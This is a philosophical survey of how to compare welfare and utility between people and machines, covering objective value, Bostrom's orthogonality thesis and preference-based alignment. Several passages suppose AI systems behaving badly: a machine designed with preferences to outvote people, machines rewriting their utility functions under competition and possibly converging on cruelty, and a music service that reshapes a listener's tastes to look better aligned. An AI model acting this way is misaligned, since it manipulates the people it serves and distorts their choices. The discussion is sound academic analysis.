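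Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing time in a music studio. Ann's utility equals her share of the time, Ben's is twice his share, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. If we double Ann's numbers, their utilities add up to 2 in every division, so all divisions are efficient, but only an equal division of the time is equitable. If Ben's numbers were a hundred times larger, we would multiply Ann's by 200 and reach the same division, so we don't need to know whose units are bigger.

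However, the answer depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose Ben can use another studio that is worth 1 to him on his original scale. The total gain from agreement is now 1, and each of them should get half, so Ben ends up with three-quarters of the time. The other studio strengthens his bargaining position without making his music matter more. The units from a bargain may therefore be useful for predicting agreements, or even for reaching them, without showing who would benefit most.

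### Utilities made to order

A programmer can change a route planner's scores from minutes to seconds, which multiplies its utilities by sixty but doesn't change the routes it chooses. If we added a machine's utilities to people's without rescaling them, the machine's programmer could give it as much weight as she liked.

Rescaling the machine's utilities prevents this trick but not a subtler one, in which the designer chooses its preferences. Suppose there are a hundred options, and a person likes fifty of them equally and the other fifty not at all. If everyone's utilities are rescaled to a variance of 1, the gap between a good and a bad option for that person is 2. Suppose the machine wants one particular option and is indifferent between the other ninety-nine. On a scale from 0 to 1, its utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.0995, so rescaling widens its gap to just over 10.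 The machine could then outvote five such people who all prefer some other option. Equal ranges would give the machine and each person a gap of 1, but that rule favors machines that treat every disagreement as all or nothing.

People can be single-minded too, but a company could design a machine's preferences to win votes, and people don't usually acquire theirs for that reason.

A designer might also build machines that really do benefit more than we do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider software minds that are cheaper to support than people, run much faster and have more intense pleasures. They call such minds "super-beneficiaries". If we could compare welfare perfectly and wanted the largest total, we might have to give them everything.

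Shulman and Bostrom point out that a compromise giving digital minds 99.99% of all resources and people 0.01% would achieve nearly everything that someone who wanted to maximise the total could ask for. If the digital minds had made the economy vastly bigger, 0.01% might also be far more than people have today. This division doesn't require an exact exchange rate between people and machines, but it does require something divisible and an enormous increase in wealth, so it wouldn't settle a dispute about whether to turn one of the machines off.

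### Copies

If Ben were a machine, his owner could get the holiday she wants by copying him, without changing his utilities. Counting Ben and his copy, holiday Y has a total of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and beats X. Doubling Ben's utilities gave the same total but changed only our description of him, while copying him may create another being with something at stake.

Software can multiply in minutes, whereas human populations grow too slowly for anyone to win an election by having children. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that giving every mind an equal vote is unworkable unless society also controls copying. Society could instead give all copies of a mind one vote between them, but if the copies can suffer, hurting a thousand of them would then count no more than hurting one.

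It may be unclear how many agents there are to compare. A company can use one trained model to run thousands of conversations at once. We could count one agent, because the conversations share one set of learned parameters, or thousands, because each runs as a separate process. The axioms don't determine which count is right, because they apply to a ranking, and all the copies may have the same one.

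Identical copies are the easiest minds to compare. *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* argues that if we can compare one brain's states with each other, we can also compare them with an identical brain's states by matching the two sets. The more two brains differ, the wider the range of reasonable comparisons becomes, until there may be no limit on it. We might therefore know exactly how one machine's loss compares with its copy's gain, but have very little idea how either compares with a human's gain or loss.

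### Minds without a shared biology

The philosophers Bob Fischer and Jeff Sebo discuss how to compare the welfare of beings made of different materials, such as carbon and silicon, starting with animals. Each animal has a welfare range, from the worst it can feel to the best. Suppose an elephant's runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it can be is at −0.09, and an ant that is 50% as badly off as it can be is at −0.0045. The elephant is therefore worse off, though the ant would be if their ranges were equal.

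These ranges are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers need something observable that varies with the intensity of feeling, such as how much information a brain processes. Fischer and Sebo don't defend that particular measure, but we have to assume that any measure we use is linked to feeling in the same way in both animals. Elephants and ants at least have nervous systems and a very distant common ancestor. A machine's feelings, if it has any, might differ in structure, function and origin, in which case the same amount of processing could go with a quite different intensity.

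When we apply Harsanyi's formula to a machine, the difficulty is in estimating V. We estimate V from our own case, so the estimate is based entirely on people, and we have no good reason to trust it for anything so unlike them. We know far more about a machine's Rᵢ than we ever will about a person's, which is mostly hidden, because we can record every parameter of the machine and every step of its training.

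Fischer and Sebo still think the comparison may become possible. Scholars once doubted that we could compare people, and later species, but researchers now have rough methods for both. Rough methods may be enough, since a firefighter choosing whether to save an elephant or an ant doesn't need an exact ratio. Machines, unlike ants, may also be able to tell us how they feel.

Fischer and Sebo recognise that this last hope needs some caution. When two patients rate their pain from 1 to 10, a doctor assumes that a 10 is about equally bad for both. We have no similar reason to assume that a machine's 10 matches a patient's, and a language model that learned about pain scales from human writing would use the numbers as people do, whatever it felt. Asking how much the patient and the machine would each pay to avoid the pain works only if money is equally useful to both. The exchange rates that researchers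 fit to language models don't provide a common scale either. If GPT-4o ranks its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, both are on GPT-4o's scale, just as Ann's opinion of Ben's happiness is on Ann's scale.

People and machines could adopt a rule like equal variance because it is fair, without claiming to know how their feelings compare. But the rule would also cover the route planner, which has a vNM utility by construction. A driver who likes scenery would then have to compromise with the planner, and its preference for short journeys would count as much as hers. Hardly anyone would accept that. Before choosing a common scale, we have to decide whose utilities belong on it, and having a utility function can't be enough to qualify. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, the planner qualifies only if it feels something. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, the planner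 qualifies only if picking the shortest route counts as wanting it.

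## Is there a standard of value that holds whatever an agent prefers?

If we refuse to count the route planner's preference for short journeys, we are judging that nothing good happens when the planner gets what it prefers. We could put every agent's utilities on one scale, with the equal variance rule for example, and still have to judge which preferences are worth satisfying. Conversely, friendship and knowledge might be good whatever anyone thinks of them, even if no scale could compare them.

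Objectivists hold that some things are worth preferring and others are not, so a preference can be mistaken even if the agent is coherent and has all the facts. Humeans, named after David Hume, reply that we can criticise a preference only for resting on a false belief or for conflicting with something else the agent cares about.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

The best-known example in favour of objectivism comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. On Monday he would rather have agony on Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays that would explain this preference.

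In Parfit's version, the man does care about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday arrives, so Humeans can easily criticise him. Suppose he is due for a slightly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays a cent to replace it with an agonising one on Tuesday. Just after midnight, he pays another cent to switch back. He is two cents poorer and has the operation he started with, so he has worked against himself.

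Objectivists therefore need an example of a man who is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, even on Tuesdays. His utility could be minus the total pain he feels on other days. Agony on Tuesday then has a utility of 0, and a pain of 1 on Wednesday has a utility of −1. He ranks all gambles by expected utility, so he obeys the four axioms and no dealer can money-pump him.

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that this man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. If he doesn't mind his pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it, he may hardly suffer, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals.

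A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), replies that Street has changed the example. Her man's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may simply be avoiding suffering, like everyone else. The post describes a test in which he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he prefers the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he prefers the intense suffering, he is truly indifferent, and his choice looks as irrational as it did in the original example.

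The post relies on the intuition that the second choice is irrational, which a Humean may not share. But anyone who does share it needs to explain the irrationality by something other than incoherence, because the man is coherent.

### Preferring things because they are good

Objectivists also point out that we often prefer things because we judge them good. When the student compares law with music, she thinks about clients, concerts and working hours, and she seems to be trying to find out which career is better. If her preference made one career better, she would only need to find out which one she preferred.

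*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related point that a preference only ranks one option above another, whereas people form preferences by reasoning with richer concepts such as "cruel", "helpful" or "beautiful", which both describe and evaluate a thing. Someone might prefer one joke to another until she realises that the first is cruel. If we know only her ranking, we can't predict what she will think of the next joke.

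In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that there are several kinds of value because there are several ways to value things. It makes sense to love a friend, respect a stranger, admire a painting and use a spanner. Someone who would exchange a friend for a slightly more amusing one, as he might exchange a spanner, values the first friend in the wrong way, rather than too little on some common scale.

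For Anderson, something is valuable if it is rational to value it in some way. This ties value to attitudes, but a person's actual attitudes may be inappropriate, so they don't determine what is valuable. Her account therefore provides a standard for judging preferences without measuring all value in a single unit. People can still make trade-offs in limited settings, such as weighing quality against cost when they buy groceries.

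### What a Humean can say

A Humean can accept all of this experience. He can agree that the student is trying to find something out, because she may not know what the careers are like or how she would feel about them after more thought. He can also agree that people choose things because they judge them good, and add that judging something good is itself an attitude, usually a more settled one than a passing desire. If so, he can criticise most of the preferences that trouble us in practice, since people like the smoker and the man who drinks poisoned wine go wrong by their own standards.

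He can also explain why the man's indifference to pain on Tuesdays seems so absurd. Animals that ignored injuries one day in seven would have left fewer descendants, so we would expect evolution to have made us care about pain every day. We would then find his indifference absurd whether or not it broke any objective standard.

In 2006 Street turned this observation into a dilemma for objectivists. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value. If it did so without regard to any independent truths about value, our values would match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. If it led us to the truths, objectivists need to explain how. A simpler explanation of why we value caring for our children is that parents who did so had more surviving descendants, whether or not caring for children was objectively good.

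One answer is that the same argument would undermine mathematics, since evolution also shaped our ability to count. But arithmetic helps explain why counting was useful. A person who sees three lions enter a cave and two leave is safer outside because one lion is still inside. By contrast, we can explain why avoiding injury was useful without assuming that injury is bad.

A better answer starts from coherence. Humeans usually say that an agent with circular preferences is making a mistake. If that is true even of an agent who doesn't care about coherence, then at least one standard holds whatever an agent prefers, and we can't dismiss other standards just because they claim to do the same. Street replies that some coherence is part of valuing anything at all. Someone who claims to want a cup of tea above everything else, but sees no reason to boil water, doesn't really want the tea. This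 reply works for means and ends, but it is less convincing for continuity or independence, because someone can violate either axiom and still plainly want things.

The Humean view also has a troubling implication, which its defenders accept. Philosophers imagine an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and has no other attitude that counts against it. On Street's view, he has reason to torture them, although everyone else has reason to stop him. Objectivists find this harder to believe than an independent fact that torture is bad, but Humeans find such a fact more mysterious than the conclusion about Caligula. The utility axioms can't settle the dispute, because Caligula's preferences satisfy them.

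### Pleasure, money and offspring

An objectivist who wants a single measure of value has to say what it measures. Pleasure is the oldest serious candidate. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed judging acts by the pleasure and pain they produce, taking into account intensity, duration and other factors. If each hour is rated on such a scale, one hour of toothache at −6 would cancel out three hours of a concert at +2.

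In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, and counting each unit as equal, whoever feels it. But suppose Ann can distinguish twenty steps between feeling nothing and her greatest pleasure, while Ben can distinguish ten. Edgeworth's unit makes Ann's greatest pleasure twice as large as Ben's, even though she may only be better at noticing small differences.

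Even a perfect scale of pleasure wouldn't show whether pleasure is all that matters. Many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that gave them pleasant illusions of friendship and success, because they want real friends. A hedonist can insist that they are mistaken, but needs an argument about value to show it, and no measurement will provide one. Pleasure does at least give us a standard that doesn't depend on preference, since agony on a Tuesday counts as much as on any other day.

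Money offers an easily measured standard of value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports the anthropologist David Graeber's definition of economic value as how much people desire an object, measured by what they would give up to get it. What people would give up depends on what they have. A collector may pay $10,000 for a stamp, while a diabetic who has only $50 can't pay more than that for insulin. These prices show who will get what in a market, but not that the stamp does more good. Prices also come from preferences, so they can't be used to correct mistaken ones.

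Biological fitness is independent of what an organism wants. It is roughly the number of offspring an organism is likely to leave in a given environment, and it helps explain why animals want food and avoid fire. But a couple who use contraception because they want only two children don't seem to be making a mistake about what is good. If copies count as offspring, a route planner installed on a million phones has higher fitness than any human.

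A more recent proposal, *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, uses logarithms to measure value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress towards its goal. This measure could apply to animals, companies and machines, but it is relative to each agent's goal. An arsonist and a firefighter could score equally well, so the measure can be used to compare how effectively they pursue their goals, but not to judge whose goal is better.

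### Clever machines with strange goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, even if value is objective, we can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover it and act accordingly. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. For example, a very capable machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

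Bostrom defines "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, for example, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

The thesis fits with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If that is right, learning more can't by itself give a machine a new goal. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate action. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

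He says the same about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Even if every fully rational agent would understand these facts and act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. Parfit's man, for example, could be very good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays, whether or not he is irrational.

Bostrom's thesis therefore doesn't refute moral realism. If a brilliant machine counted sand, that wouldn't show that counting sand is worthwhile, just as a poisoner's brilliance doesn't show that murder is permissible. Realists who think a person can know what is right and not care can accept the thesis.

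Other realists think moral knowledge always motivates. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of the combinations of goals and intelligence that he allows. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's man to argue more modestly that the thesis may be correct but we shouldn't take it for granted.

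The disagreement is largely about whether moral understanding comes with general intelligence. A machine could learn to predict perfectly which acts people call wrong without accepting that anything is wrong, much as an atheist can know what a religion forbids. A realist can answer that a machine able to work out physics and mathematics from scattered evidence would need some special blind spot to miss moral truths. This is a fair challenge to Bostrom's second reason but a weaker one to his first, since people often know what they ought to do and want something else more.

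### Agreement under pressure

Capable machines might also develop similar goals for a different reason. In 2020 James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued that a machine among others of similar power would have reason to change its own utility function, because the others would treat it differently if they could see its goals.

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and needs steel from a supplier that delivers in return for a promise to pay later. With the steel, the machine can make 100 paperclips if it doesn't pay and 80 if it does. Without the steel, it can make 20. The supplier can read the machine's utility function, sees that it would never pay, and sends nothing. Now suppose the machine rewrites its utility function to subtract 30 for a broken promise. Not paying is then worth 70 and paying is worth 80, so the supplier knows the machine will pay and sends the steel,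 and the machine ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 20.

Miller and his colleagues then consider a much harsher environment, in which many machines with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. The machines can't agree to limit the competition, and any machine slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. If a machine that gives 60% of its utility's weight to beating others gets more resources than one that gives 50%, the second machine must catch up or die. The same pressure continues at 70% and 80%. The survivors end up abandoning nearly all of their original goals and may all have almost the same utility function.

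The argument counts against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. It does not count against a weaker version, in which each combination is possible in some environment. Miller and his colleagues also stress that convergence may not happen. For example, aggressive machines may do well among passive ones but badly among each other, in which case a mixture of the two would survive.

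Even if the machines converged, that would not make their shared utility correct. When astronomers in different countries calculate the same orbit, their agreement is evidence because they would have agreed on a different orbit if the planet had moved differently. The machines, however, would agree on whatever attracted allies and resources. If cruelty did this better than kindness, they would converge on cruelty. Each machine would also have preferred a pact that let it keep more of its original goal, so the result is bad by all of their original standards.

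We should be just as careful in interpreting the result if every capable machine turned out to be kind. Objective value might explain it, but so might similar training or the advantages of being trusted.

### Judging a machine by its role

Developers have to decide what a machine should aim for even though philosophers disagree about objective value. Most use preferences, for example in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between answers.

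*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that developers should aim for norms suited to a system's social role, rather than preferences, and that these should be norms the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, admits that it may not know what its user wants. It helps her think through a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, gives her deeper values priority over a passing request, and refuses to harm other people for her.

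The paper argues that people who give feedback often already judge answers against a standard. Developers usually ask them which answer is more helpful or truthful, or follows the instructions better, rather than which one they personally like. Someone who can't stand poetry can still recognise the better of two sonnets, and her choice is then evidence about a standard for sonnets rather than a report of her tastes.

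Different questions can also call for different ways of combining people's answers. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but they don't settle whether developers should build the model. The paper suggests that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto, even if they are a small minority.

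This proposal doesn't rely on objective value. Part of its appeal, according to the paper, is that people can agree on rules for a machine without agreeing on which results are better overall. A vegetarian and a butcher could accept the same rules for self-driving cars. But some roles are themselves bad, such as assistant blackmailer, so somebody has to decide which roles are acceptable. The paper's answer is that the norms must be ones that no stakeholder could reasonably reject. However, those who negotiate the agreement can't settle who counts as a stakeholder or which objections are reasonable just by agreeing among themselves.

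### Ninety-four papers on human values

Smart and colleagues examined what researchers mean when they say they are aligning AI with human values. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training language models and other systems with human feedback, and kept the 94 that dealt with values more than in passing. Two people read each paper and answered the same list of questions about it.

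| Finding | Share of papers | How often readers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 86% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Does not say whose values | 91% | 80% |

The sample makes some of these results less surprising. Papers that cite work on human feedback will tend to use preferences, and, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge, the method itself trains a model to maximise a score. Some of their questions were also hard to answer. The readers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper treats value as one thing or many.

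The lack of definitions is harder to attribute to the choice of papers, because the researchers kept only papers that treat values as a central topic. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, another review, covers 172 papers and also reports that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

Smart and colleagues go further, claiming that anyone who optimises preferences must at least believe that values are individual, static and all of one kind. This seems too strong. One utility function can include several basic values, such as liberty and equality. A person can also prefer that her town keep its traditions, or that her own tastes change. The review's description fits many of the models in these papers, but it doesn't hold for preferences in general.

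### In defence of preferences

Critics of relying on preferences sometimes underrate its advantages. People usually know more about their own lives than a developer does, and a developer can ask them. A machine that ignored its users' preferences and pursued their objective good instead would need the right theory of the good, and its users would have little protection if the theory was wrong. Parfit's man is imaginary, but a real person whose preference looks absurd to a developer often has a reason that the developer hasn't thought of.

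Someone who bases value on preferences doesn't have to accept every choice at face value. A machine could aim for what a person would prefer if she were better informed, so it would warn her that a wine was poisoned before pouring it. Developers can also learn something from people's choices without a complete definition of value.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts part of this defence. It treats preferences as useful evidence of what people value, but not as what machines should ultimately serve. The difference matters little for a machine that books train tickets, but much more for one that can change what people want.

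*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that shapes what people want. Suppose a music service can satisfy 60% of a listener's requests for rare jazz. If it gradually teaches her to like the cheap recordings it already owns, it can satisfy 95% of her requests, and under this definition it counts as better aligned.

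Forbidding any change that the listener would have refused beforehand would protect her, but it would also let a child who hates reading refuse ever to learn to enjoy it. Information won't always settle such cases, because the child may know what reading involves and still dislike it, while the adult she becomes may be glad that somebody made her persist. An objectivist can say that reading is worth enjoying, whereas a Humean has to appeal to attitudes, whether the parents' or the child's later ones, and the music service could appeal to its listener's later attitudes too.
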